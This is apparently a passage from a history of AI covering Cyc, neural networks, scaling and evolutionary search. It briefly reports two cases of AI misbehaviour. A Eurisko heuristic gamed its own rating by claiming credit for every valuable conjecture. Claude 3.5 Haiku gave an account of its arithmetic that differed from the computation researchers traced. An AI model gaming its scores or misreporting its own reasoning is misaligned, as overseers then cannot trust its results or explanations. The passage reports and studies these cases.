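Lenat had first tried to avoid the bottleneck by having programs discover things for themselves. His Automated Mathematician (AM), finished in 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly less restrictive version may be more interesting. AM made new concepts by altering the short programs that defined old ones. It arrived at the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat recognised these in the output and gave them their names. After that, AM produced little of interest unless he added heuristics.

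He explained this with a rough count. Each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so 250 heuristics would yield about 250 × 24 ÷ 24 = 250 discoveries and then no more.

His next program, Eurisko, could therefore write new heuristics as well. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, while Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Eurisko won that year and again in 1982, under changed rules. Lenat went through the results every morning, deleting bad heuristics and adding good ones, and gave himself 60 per cent of the credit. Without supervision, the program could go badly wrong. One heuristic gained almost the highest possible rating by entering its own name as a discoverer of every valuable conjecture.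 Eurisko too eventually stopped finding anything new.

Lenat concluded that both programs had relied on the knowledge he had put into them and had exhausted it. He thought people don't run out in the same way because they can draw analogies from everything else they know, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an invasion. As he put it in 1995, "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". He thought a program would have to start with a great deal of ordinary knowledge, and he saw no way to supply it except by typing it in.

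Lenat began Cyc (from "encyclopedia") in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) set out the plan and illustrated it with a rule from a medical expert system: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the answer is yes, then the patient has x. The rule looks sound to people because they know what doctors, questions and answers are. To a computer these terms are only labels, so the paper rewrote the rule with code names such as "F083" to show how little it contains. The rule fails if, for example, x is something patients lie about.

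Cyc was supposed to find such exceptions by itself, so that the doctor who wrote the rule would not have to think of them. The doctor would have to link "asking in an interview" to the more general concept of querying, which was already in the system. Querying is a kind of communicating, and it also involves remembering. The entry for communicating already lists its requirements, which are that the listener must understand the speaker and the speaker must want to communicate. Remembering requires an accurate memory. The system would negate these requirements to propose six exceptions to the medical rule. For instance, the patient may have misunderstood the question, been unwilling to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly. This is an elegant answer to brittleness, but somebody must first do the work of describing communication, memory and everything else at that level of generality.

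### What an assertion looks like

Cyc's basic unit is the assertion, a single statement in a logical language. Lenat's 1995 examples, put into English, include "You have to be awake to eat" and the observation that half a lump of peanut butter is peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Nobody prints such things, because readers already know them. In simplified notation, the assertion that people are mortal is:

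`(implies (isa ?X Person) (mortal ?X))`

Here `?X` stands for anything, and `isa` means "is a member of the class". Cyc treats each event, such as an act of giving, as its own object, with separate assertions for the giver, the receiver and any other details. If "giving" only linked a giver, a receiver and a gift, there would be nowhere to record the date.

A short sentence can have several meanings. Lenat and colleagues found six possible readings of the statement that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. The wings might, for example, be small compared with a metre stick, with other parts of the bird, or with the wings of most water birds. The statement in their encyclopedia meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of water birds. The researchers made six relations so that an author could record any of these readings.

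Most assertions hold only by default and only in some contexts. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, but this fails in the dark and during heart surgery. Cyc attaches each assertion to one or more contexts, which state their assumptions, such as adequate light. Cyc's builders first gave assertions numerical certainties, as in MYCIN, but later abandoned nearly all of them. Lenat objected that dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and that any two of those numbers could then be weighed against each other. Cyc instead gathers arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

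A few general assertions can replace many particular ones. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995, and one assertion stated that any two were likely to be independent unless one was a special case of the other. Without it, Cyc would have needed about a million more assertions, such as "Doctors are rarely plumbers".

### Thirty million assertions

The 1985 plan had two stages. A small team would first encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. Up to 50 less specialised workers would then add the remaining 30,000 or so by copying the entry for a similar article and editing it, so that "Pewter" would serve as the starting point for another alloy. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the planners expected each worker to enter a paragraph a day:

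30,000 paragraphs ÷ 200 working days a year = 150 person-years

The paper gives the total of 150, which implies a 200-day year. The planners left out their own slower work on the first articles and the first half of the common-sense knowledge. They assumed that most of this knowledge would emerge from the first few hundred articles. In the autumn of 1985 each new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that this would fall to one for every ten articles.

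It took far longer. According to Liu, in *Cyc*, a history of the project published in 2025, the knowledge base reached about 30 million assertions after 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is roughly $100,000 per person-year and $7 per assertion. Lenat himself gave totals for 1995, and press reports supply figures for about 2002. Assuming 250 working days a year, they imply very uneven progress:

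| Date | Assertions so far | Person-years so far | Added per person per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1 million | 100 | 40 |
| About 2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | 4 |
| Liu's total | 30 million | 2,000 | 81 |

The counts are weak evidence of any trend, because they probably don't measure the same kind of work throughout. Liu suggests that many of the later assertions came from commercial projects, where clients had already written down their business rules. That could explain the last figure without the acceleration that Lenat had hoped for.

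The total is two-thirds of Turing's 3,000 worker-years, and it may have produced more material than he thought necessary. Cyc had about 1.5 million terms in 2017, so identifying one takes about 20 binary digits. If an assertion contains four terms on average, 30 million assertions amount to about 2.4 × 10^9 binary digits, more than twice what Turing allowed for the imitation game. The comparison is crude because a program is more than a list of assertions. But Cyc still could not hold an ordinary conversation, so the quantity of material was evidently not the main obstacle.

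Lenat never intended people to write all of Cyc's knowledge by hand. He compared the first million assertions to the water that primes a pump. With enough knowledge, Cyc would start to read English and learn for itself. The expected date for this kept moving later. Lenat and Guha (1990) argued in *CYC*, their report at the midpoint of the planned decade, that the project might conclude within five years. In 1995 Lenat wrote that the system was nearing the point where it could support reading and learning. In 2001 he expected 100 million assertions by 2007. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) quoted him on the "doneness" of Cyc and described its move into business.

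One of the customers in that article was the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", an operation on the sac around the heart. Cyc turned the request into a database search and listed the reasons for selecting each patient. Lenat, who died in 2023, later said that the clinic's project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 per cent of the assertions used to answer questions were already in Cyc. If so, the general knowledge was reusable. This is the best evidence in the project's favour, but nobody outside the company, Cycorp, could check the figure. Cycorp did not enter Cyc in public benchmarks, and Liu found no commercial use that went beyond the ordinary methods of expert systems, data integration and information retrieval.

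### Why it stalled

Part of the trouble was the amount of knowledge that people never state. The planners counted encyclopedia paragraphs, but a reader needs to know much more than a paragraph says. Their first article was about coke, the fuel made from coal. It did not mention that people make a product only if it is worth more than its ingredients, or that half a piece of coke is still coke. "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened" makes sense only to someone who knows that news of famous people travels and that the dead don't hear it. This unstated knowledge largely explains why 150 person-years was too low, although the later figure of 2,000 also included commercial work that was not in the plan.

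Exceptions were a smaller problem for Cyc than for earlier systems, because its developers could record them neatly using default assertions and contexts. They still had to supply the exceptions, or the general knowledge from which Cyc could derive them.

Interactions between rules are harder to control, because an author who adds a rule can't check it against all the others. XCON's 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue remains a statue after it is melted. Its developers had correctly entered that bronze stays bronze when it melts, and the engine applied this to the statue too. Dividing the knowledge into contexts limits such errors, but choosing the right context for a new assertion could take a trained person several minutes.

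Inference was slow partly because the language was so expressive. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) illustrates the need for such a language with two sentences, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". They have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. A general inference engine is far too slow when the language can record this difference and also what one person believes another person wants. No engine for a language that rich can be sure of finding every valid conclusion, and Lenat gave up that aim early. Cycorp's engineers made inference workable with still more hand-programming, writing over 1,000 special-purpose reasoners that took shortcuts on common kinds of question. They kept the general engine as a last resort until 2010, when they switched it off because the system ran faster without it.

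Cyc's dependence on people did the most damage, because every other problem had to be solved by human labour. A learning system can correct its own parameters after a mistake, but when Cyc failed, an employee had to find the cause and write a correction. Cyc was supposed to end this dependence by learning to read. By Lenat's own argument, however, a program needs common sense to understand English, and needs to understand English to acquire common sense without extensive hand-coding. He expected a million hand-written assertions to break this circle, but thirty million did not. In a 2006 test, Cycorp's system translated sentences into its logical language correctly about half the time, and in 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that people still checked every new assertion by hand. The threshold may lie higher, perhaps at the 100 million that Lenat mentioned in 2001, but nobody has a reason to keep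 paying for the project if the threshold rises whenever it is passed.

### The case for writing it down

Cyc failed to write down common sense, but programming by hand succeeds every day in areas where people have already made the rules. A payroll program applies tax rates set by a legislature, so there is no good reason to have it infer them from old payslips. Banking, railway signalling and computer operating systems also depend on procedures that programmers wrote by hand. XCON belongs in this group because Digital had designed the parts whose combinations its rules described, whereas nobody had drawn up rules in advance for measles or peanut butter.

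Hand-written rules also allow inspection. If the school nurse's program sends a car home, anyone can read the three steps and see which one is at fault. Lenat and Marcus made this the centre of their case against relying on language models alone. They argued that a trustworthy system should be able to answer "Why is that?" repeatedly until it reaches basic facts, and give a source for each. They listed 15 other requirements, including deduction, analogy, and revising a belief when new information arrives. The language models of 2023 produced plausible answers that were not necessarily correct. ChatGPT had supported a medical answer with a convincing reference to a nonexistent journal article. It also wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but then could not answer whether he dies during the play. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining language models with a system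 like Cyc.

The part of this argument about ability has proved wrong. In 1995 Lenat said that statistics could not determine who "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". By about 2020, networks trained on text could interpret most such sentences correctly. The models of 2026 do so routinely, and they also handle long chains of reasoning that the 2023 models could not sustain. The networks acquired common sense without anyone writing it down as assertions, which Lenat had considered impossible.

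The demand for traceable reasons has held up better. A 2026 model can explain its answer step by step, but the same network generates that explanation, which need not describe the computation that produced the answer. In Cyc, the chain of assertions that explains an answer is also the computation that produced it. The two approaches can now be combined in mathematics and some software. A model can write a proof, and a separate proof checker can test every step using hand-written rules of logic. No such checker exists for a medical opinion or a prediction about what a neighbour will do, where the premises themselves are in doubt.

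That gap is the strongest remaining reason to build a large store of explicit knowledge, and some researchers still want one. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose resource "still persists". The paper's 32 authors include veterans of Cyc. Such a store would have to be reliable enough to catch a machine's mistakes, though it would no longer have to teach the machine what everybody knows. Its builders would still have to state exceptions and keep entries up to date, as the staff of XCON and Cyc did.

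## How did learning machines become the main route?

While Newell and Simon were writing programs that reasoned, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was designing a machine that would learn rather than have its knowledge programmed in. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) asked in what form a brain stores information and how the stored information affects recognition and behaviour. He answered with a theory of a simplified nervous system, the perceptron, which stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections.

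### The perceptron

Rosenblatt's group had a working machine, the Mark I, by about 1960. It had 400 light cells in a square grid. Fixed random wiring connected the cells to 512 detectors, and each detector switched on or off according to the light on the cells wired to it. Only the weights between the detectors and the output units could change. Small motors adjusted them by turning variable resistors.

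An output unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. It gives 1 if the total is above 0, and 0 otherwise. By the early 1960s Rosenblatt had settled on this rule for correcting it:

change in weight = (target − output) × input

The same rule updates the bias, treating it as the weight on an input that is always 1. The mail filter described earlier compared the target with the total, but the perceptron compares the target with its final yes or no, so a right answer leaves the weights and bias unchanged.

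Suppose a unit has two light cells as inputs and should give 1 only when both are lit. It gives 1 when its total is above 0, and otherwise 0. Its weights start at 2 and 2, and its bias at −1. When light falls on the first cell alone, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the unit wrongly gives 1. The target minus the output is −1, so the first weight drops to 1 and the bias to −2. The second weight stays at 2 because its input was 0. The total is now −2 with no light, −1 with only the first cell lit, 0 with only the second, and 1 with both, so the unit gives the right answer in all four cases.

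Rosenblatt could also guarantee that the rule would find weights that solve a task after a limited number of corrections, provided such weights exist. A bound Albert Novikoff published in 1962 limits the two-cell task to 51 corrections if the weights and bias start at 0.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to find which tasks those are. Their *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967) classified geometrical properties by the kind of computation needed to recognise them. They expanded the theory into a book, *Perceptrons* (1969).

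The best-known result concerns "exclusive or", the task that also defeated Turing's B-type networks. A unit connected directly to two cells should give 1 when exactly one of them is lit. That sets four conditions:

| Lit cells | Condition on the total |
|---|---|
| none | bias ≤ 0 |
| first only | weight 1 + bias > 0 |
| second only | weight 2 + bias > 0 |
| both | weight 1 + weight 2 + bias ≤ 0 |

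Adding the two middle conditions gives weight 1 + weight 2 + 2 × bias > 0. Adding the first and last gives weight 1 + weight 2 + 2 × bias ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies all four conditions.

Rosenblatt's machine could still solve the task, because a detector can combine cells before the output unit does. If a detector switches on only when both cells are lit, the task can be solved with a weight of 1 for each cell, −2 for the detector and a bias of 0. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many cells a single detector must be connected to. To decide whether the number of lit cells is odd, a perceptron needs at least one detector connected to every cell, which on the Mark I's grid means all 400. To decide whether a drawn figure is all in one piece, any fixed number of cells per detector becomes too few as the grid grows. *Minsky the Theorist* (2016)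 connects the two tasks through a closed curve. A line between two points crosses the curve an odd number of times if one point is inside and the other outside, so a machine that can't tell odd from even can't separate inside from outside this way.

These theorems are correct, but they apply only to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, not to networks whose detectors can also learn. In 1969, nobody in the field had a good general method for training these inner detectors, which engineers call hidden units. Minsky and Papert also offered an "intuitive judgment", which turned out to be wrong, that the extension to several layers would be sterile, and they called for research to confirm or reject it.

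*Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online course, compares each theorem in the 1969 book *Perceptrons* with what people took it to mean. The book proved that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute the exclusive-or function, and people came to believe that neural networks in general cannot. The chapter calls this the most consequential misinterpretation in the history of AI. That is hard to accept in full, because some of the leading groups had already changed course by the mid-1960s. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had failed to train networks with several adjustable layers and turned to signal filters, and another group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute moved towards a robot that reasoned with symbols.

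The sociologist Olazaran argues that the "official" reading of the debate, that the critics had shown neural networks must be abandoned, came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funds and authority. Papert took a partly similar view in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?*, which retold the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, competing for money from the Pentagon's research agency. *Perceptrons* gave good reasons to stop building single-layer machines, and it also gave people who wanted the money for other work a respectable argument against the rest of neural network research. But the field would probably have stalled even without the book, because it couldn't train hidden units.

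### Sending the error backwards

The perceptron's rule needs a target for every unit it corrects. People can supply one for the output, but they don't know what a hidden unit should have done. Backpropagation replaces the missing target with the rate at which the final score would change if the hidden unit's value changed slightly.

A small example network has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The inputs are 1 and 2, and their weights are 0.6 and −0.3. The hidden unit adds the weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total). The output is the hidden unit's value times a third weight, 0.4. The target is 1, and the score is again −½ × (target − output)².

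In the forward run, the hidden total is 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0, which the curve turns into 0.5. The output is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is 0.8 too low.

The backward pass starts from that shortfall:

1. The score rises at a rate of 0.8 as the output rises.
2. The output is the third weight times 0.5, so the rate for the third weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
3. The output is also the hidden value times 0.4, so the rate for the hidden value is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.
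4. The curve has a slope of 0.25 at this point, so the rate for the hidden total is 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08.
5. The first two weights multiply inputs of 1 and 2, so their rates are 0.08 × 1 = 0.08 and 0.08 × 2 = 0.16.

The gradient is therefore 0.08, 0.16 and 0.4. Adding it to the weights gives 0.68, −0.14 and 0.8. The hidden total is now 0.4, the hidden value about 0.6, and the output about 0.48, so one correction has removed more than a third of the error.

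Step 4 saves computation because the program worked out the figure of 0.08 once and used it for both input weights. It could have used the same figure for a thousand. In a large network, the forward run takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The backward pass takes about two of each, one pair to carry the rate back through the weight and the other to find the weight's entry in the gradient. Computing the whole gradient therefore takes about as much arithmetic as two more forward runs, however many parameters there are. The method Minsky described in 1961, which changes each parameter slightly and measures the effect, needs an extra run for every parameter.

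The result also applies beyond neural networks. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983 that for any calculation built from ordinary arithmetic, computing all the rates of change together takes no more than about five times as many steps as the calculation itself. The main drawback is memory use, because the program has to keep the values from the forward run until the backward pass has used them.

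The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the method behind backpropagation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors, and Paul Werbos proposed using it in learning systems in his 1974 thesis. Few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* in *Nature* in 1986. In one experiment, a network with two hidden units learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical, after 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns.

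A second experiment used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 104 facts about who was whose father, aunt or nephew. The researchers trained a network on 100 of the facts, and it then got the other four right. Four facts make a very small test. The hidden units are better evidence, because they had come to represent concepts that a knowledge engineer would have written down. Although each person was entered only as a label, some units responded to nationality and others to a person's generation or branch of the family.

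### From postcodes to ImageNet

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. It had 9,760 parameters, trained on 7,291 images for three days on a workstation, and misread about 5 per cent of new digits. Commercial cheque-reading machines later used similar networks. On most other problems, methods that were easier to train performed as well, and many researchers lost interest in neural networks again in the 1990s.

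Neural networks came back after a contest in 2012. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that paid online workers sorted into categories, and programs in its yearly contest had to recognise a thousand of those categories. A program had five guesses for each picture and failed if all were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with eight layers of adjustable weights, later known as AlexNet.

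| | AlexNet in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 60 million |
| Training images | 1.2 million |
| Training time | five to six days on two graphics cards |
| Error of the winning entry | 15.3% |
| Error of the runner-up | 26.2% |

The winning entry averaged the answers of several networks, some of which had trained on extra pictures. A single network without that help still had an error of about 18 per cent, so the averaging doesn't explain the gap between the winner and the runner-up, which relied on visual features that people had designed. Within a few years nearly every entrant used a neural network.

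### What had been missing

The training method was essentially the same as in 1986, so it doesn't explain the delay. The usual possible explanations are that enough computing power, enough data and a set of improvements to the training came only later.

The case for **computing** is the strongest. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A workstation of the late 1980s, doing roughly a million a second, would have needed about 15,000 years. An experiment in 2010 also came close to a controlled test. Dan Cireşan and colleagues used plain backpropagation, an old method, to train a network on a standard set of handwritten digits. They made the network large, added distorted copies of the training images, and ran it on a graphics card about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. It made 35 mistakes in 10,000, the best result then known.

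**Training improvements** mattered too. The S-shaped curve in the worked example has a slope of at most 0.25, so ten layers of such units can shrink the backward signal to a millionth of its size, leaving the first layers hardly able to learn, unless large weights make up for it. AlexNet used units that pass on positive totals unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Their slope is 1 whenever they are active, and in Krizhevsky's test a small network with such units learned about six times as fast as one with a traditional curve. In 2022 the engineer Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's postcode network and cut its errors by about 60 per cent by adding modern methods, without adding any images. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days.

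Karpathy then gave the network about seven times as many images, which removed only about a fifth of the remaining errors. Data therefore seems to have mattered least for digits, but digits are an easy case. Even 1.2 million photographs were too few for AlexNet's 60 million parameters, and the network tended to memorise them. Training it required adding shifted and mirrored copies and switching off half the units in some layers at random. A network of that size would have been of little use without a dataset like ImageNet, however fast the computer.

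These causes also reinforced each other. Researchers find training improvements by trying them, and they can try very few on a machine that takes three days per attempt. Some of the delay was still avoidable, because the simpler units need no special hardware and Kunihiko Fukushima had used them in Japan in 1969.

### Predicting the next word

A network can learn to predict the next word in a document without hand-labelled data, because the document already contains the answer. The networks most commonly used for language in the mid-2010s read one word at a time, and couldn't start a step until they had finished the one before. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published the transformer, which could process all the words in a training passage at once.

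In a transformer, an operation called attention updates the representation of each word with information from other words. In the sentence "The dog ignored the bowl because it was empty", the network computes a score for how well "it" matches each word. If "bowl" scores 2, "dog" scores 0, and the rest score too low to matter, the network raises e to the power of each score, giving 7.4 and 1, and divides by the sum to get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The new representation of "it" therefore takes 88 per cent of its information from "bowl". Training shapes the parameters that produce the scores, so nobody writes a rule about pronouns. During training, a graphics processor can do these calculations for all the words at once. The large version of the first transformer trained for three and a half days on eight processors and beat every earlier system on a standard test of translation from English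 to German.

OpenAI then trained transformers on ever more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues there measured how the results depended on size, using the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. When they matched the model's size and the amount of data to the available computing, the loss was proportional to computing^−0.05. Ten times the computing therefore lowered the loss by 11 per cent, for example from 3.0 to 2.67. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 20 equally likely words, and a loss of 2.67 to a choice among about 14.

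That is a small improvement for a tenfold increase, but it was predictable over many orders of magnitude. According to the online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws*, leading teams fit the curve to a series of small models, then commit a year of computer time on the assumption that the curve will continue. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), by then chief science officer of Anthropic, still recommended using the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss does not cover the later stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

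GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The cost follows from backpropagation. The forward run takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token and the backward pass about 4:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. It was also too large for the amount of data it was trained on. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered about 68 per cent of the questions in a broad exam correctly, while the larger model answered 60 per cent correctly.

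### The size of the largest runs

The computation used to train OpenAI's models grew more than 50-million-fold in eight years, according to estimates in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), which first appeared in *The New York Times*. The table also includes AlexNet and GPT-3, using the figures above.

| Model | Year | FLOP to train |
|---|---|---|
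| AlexNet | 2012 | 5 × 10^17 |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra, 10^27 FLOP, is the largest known for any training run. OpenAI doesn't publish the number, but it is consistent with what the company has disclosed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that this was OpenAI's largest run and used more than 100,000 graphics processors. If each delivered 10^15 FLOP per second in practice, which is reasonable for current chips, 100,000 of them would take 10 million seconds, or just under four months, to perform 10^27 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI had earlier identified xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

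The growth has not been steady. GPT-5, released in 2025, took less computing to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributed this to new returns from the stage after pretraining, which OpenAI hadn't yet learned to scale up, and correctly predicted that the next flagship would be larger again. The gains from that stage show in Epoch AI's combined index of test results. According to its *Trends in AI*, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training improved by 6 points a year.

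A bigger training run also doesn't guarantee a better model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each needed less than 10^26 FLOP, some far less, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. They included models that were ahead of all others when they were released. Better methods can evidently replace a good deal of computing, although the largest Claude models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, since McCandlish said only "most".

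### What learned models can do

Learning had succeeded on narrow tasks such as checkers, speech recognition and the board game Go long before this. The models of late 2026 are much more general. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and that it has already helped to solve open problems that mathematicians had worked on for a long time.

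Their record on ordinary office work is less impressive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that led its index, real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This may be partly because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is hard to score, though the summary doesn't break down the failures. A proof checker can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run a program against tests, but there is no such test for a research institute's report.

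### The price of the route

Money is the most visible resource that learning machines require. Epoch AI finds that the computing used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Chip performance per dollar has lately improved by about 49 per cent a year. Together, the two increases roughly account for the growth in computing (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2), and higher spending contributed most of it. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Bhatia reports that the energy needed to train the largest models doubles every year. The demand for data is just as large.

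The makers of a learned model also often can't explain why it does what it does. They know every parameter and every step of the arithmetic, but nothing labels what each parameter does. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model answered particular questions. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable copy and followed the influence of one feature on another. They then checked the result by suppressing features in the original to see whether the answer changed as expected.

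The researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. This explanation came from text about arithmetic and did not match the computation the researchers had traced.

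This was an advance because it found a cause that nobody had programmed and that differed from the model's own explanation. But analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of expert work, and the group judged that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. An engineer at Digital who found a fault in XCON could look up the rule responsible and rewrite it, whereas the makers of a language model usually have to train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, then test whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has changed.

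## What has evolutionary search produced?

Evolutionary search has produced much less than learning, and a similar early experiment did worse than chance. In the summer of 1957, Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried to get an IBM 704 to write its own programs by trial and error. The computer solved the problems he set, but The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* quoted him as "not satisfied by the way it came about".

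### A thousand times slower than chance

Friedberg simulated a tiny computer called Herman. Each program had 64 instructions of 14 bits each, so there were 2^896, or about 10^270, possible programs. One task was to compute the AND of two stored bits (1 only if both are 1) and put the answer in a given place.

A program called the Learner kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 locations and used one at a time. After every run, a program called the Teacher checked the answer, and the Learner credited each success to all the instructions then in use. Friedberg (1958) described the principle as choosing, for each location, the instruction most often associated with a successful result. The Learner also occasionally replaced a candidate with a new random instruction. Like evolutionary search, the method used random variation and selection, but it scored single instructions and had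 no population of competing programs.

The machine learned a few very simple tasks. According to Minsky, it took about 1,000 times as long as drawing an entirely new random program for each trial until one worked.

One reason was the "Mesa Phenomenon", in which small changes to a program don't affect how well it performs. For example, if a program jumps back and forth forever between two instructions, changing any of the other 62 instructions makes no difference. A completely new program at least has another chance of success.

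The other reason was that credit did not reliably go to the useful instructions. A program that always answers 0 is right about AND for three of the four inputs, so useless instructions get credit on three runs out of four. A useful instruction may also need a particular partner elsewhere in the program, and it earns nothing extra until that partner is present. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem. If a million decisions lead to a win at chess and each gets a millionth of the credit, the machine learns almost nothing about which ones mattered. Backpropagation later solved it for neural networks.

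Friedberg, Dunham and North revised the machine several times and sometimes gave it a few useful instructions to start with. In *A Learning Machine* (1959), they compared versions with and without the scoring mechanism and reported that grading individual instructions can help. Minsky disagreed, saying that the improved system was still slightly worse than chance and that the improvements had worked only by making the search more random.

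The two sides made different comparisons, and both could be right. Scoring may help a machine that changes its program a little at a time, even if the machine still does worse than drawing whole programs at random. But for anyone who wants a working program, the comparison with random drawing is the one that matters. The clearest success in the 1959 paper came from dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order of difficulty, and Minsky noted that this demonstration did not use the scoring mechanism.

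### Breeding whole designs

Later methods scored each design as a whole and, if it did well, copied all of it with changes, so a useful part survived together with the parts it depended on.

Lawrence Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh evolved finite-state machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence, and described the work in a 1966 book. Such a machine is always in one of a few states. When it receives a symbol, it outputs a symbol and moves to a next state, and both depend only on the symbol received and the current state. Each machine produced an offspring through a random change, which could add or delete a state, change the starting state or an output, or redirect a move between states. The half of the parents and offspring that predicted best went on to the next round.

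On the sequence 010101…, a one-state machine that always predicts 1 as the next symbol is right half the time. If a mutation changes its output after a 1 to 0, it is right every time. One state is not enough for 001001…, because the symbol after a 0 is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. The machine needs a second state to track whether one or two 0s have arrived since the last 1, and only a mutation that adds a state can provide it.

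One of Fogel's sequences marked each whole number as prime or not prime. The search produced a one-state machine that always predicted "not prime", which is right for 75 of the first 100 numbers and for a growing share after that. When the researchers gave more credit for correctly predicting primes, the rarer symbol, they got machines that treated multiples of 2 and 3 as not prime.

In Berlin, the engineering students Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies, which make random changes to numerical parameters. They first used them to design physical objects, including a strip of six flat plates joined by five hinges in a wind tunnel. Each hinge had 51 positions, so the strip had 51^5, or about 345 million, possible shapes. Starting from a zigzag, the experimenters moved the hinges at random, measured the drag, and kept the new shape if the drag was lower. After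 a few hundred trials the strip was almost flat, which is the shape with the least drag. Schwefel then used the same procedure on a nozzle built from interchangeable rings. Its efficiency rose from about 55 to nearly 80 per cent, and its final shape had a series of bulges that no theory had predicted.

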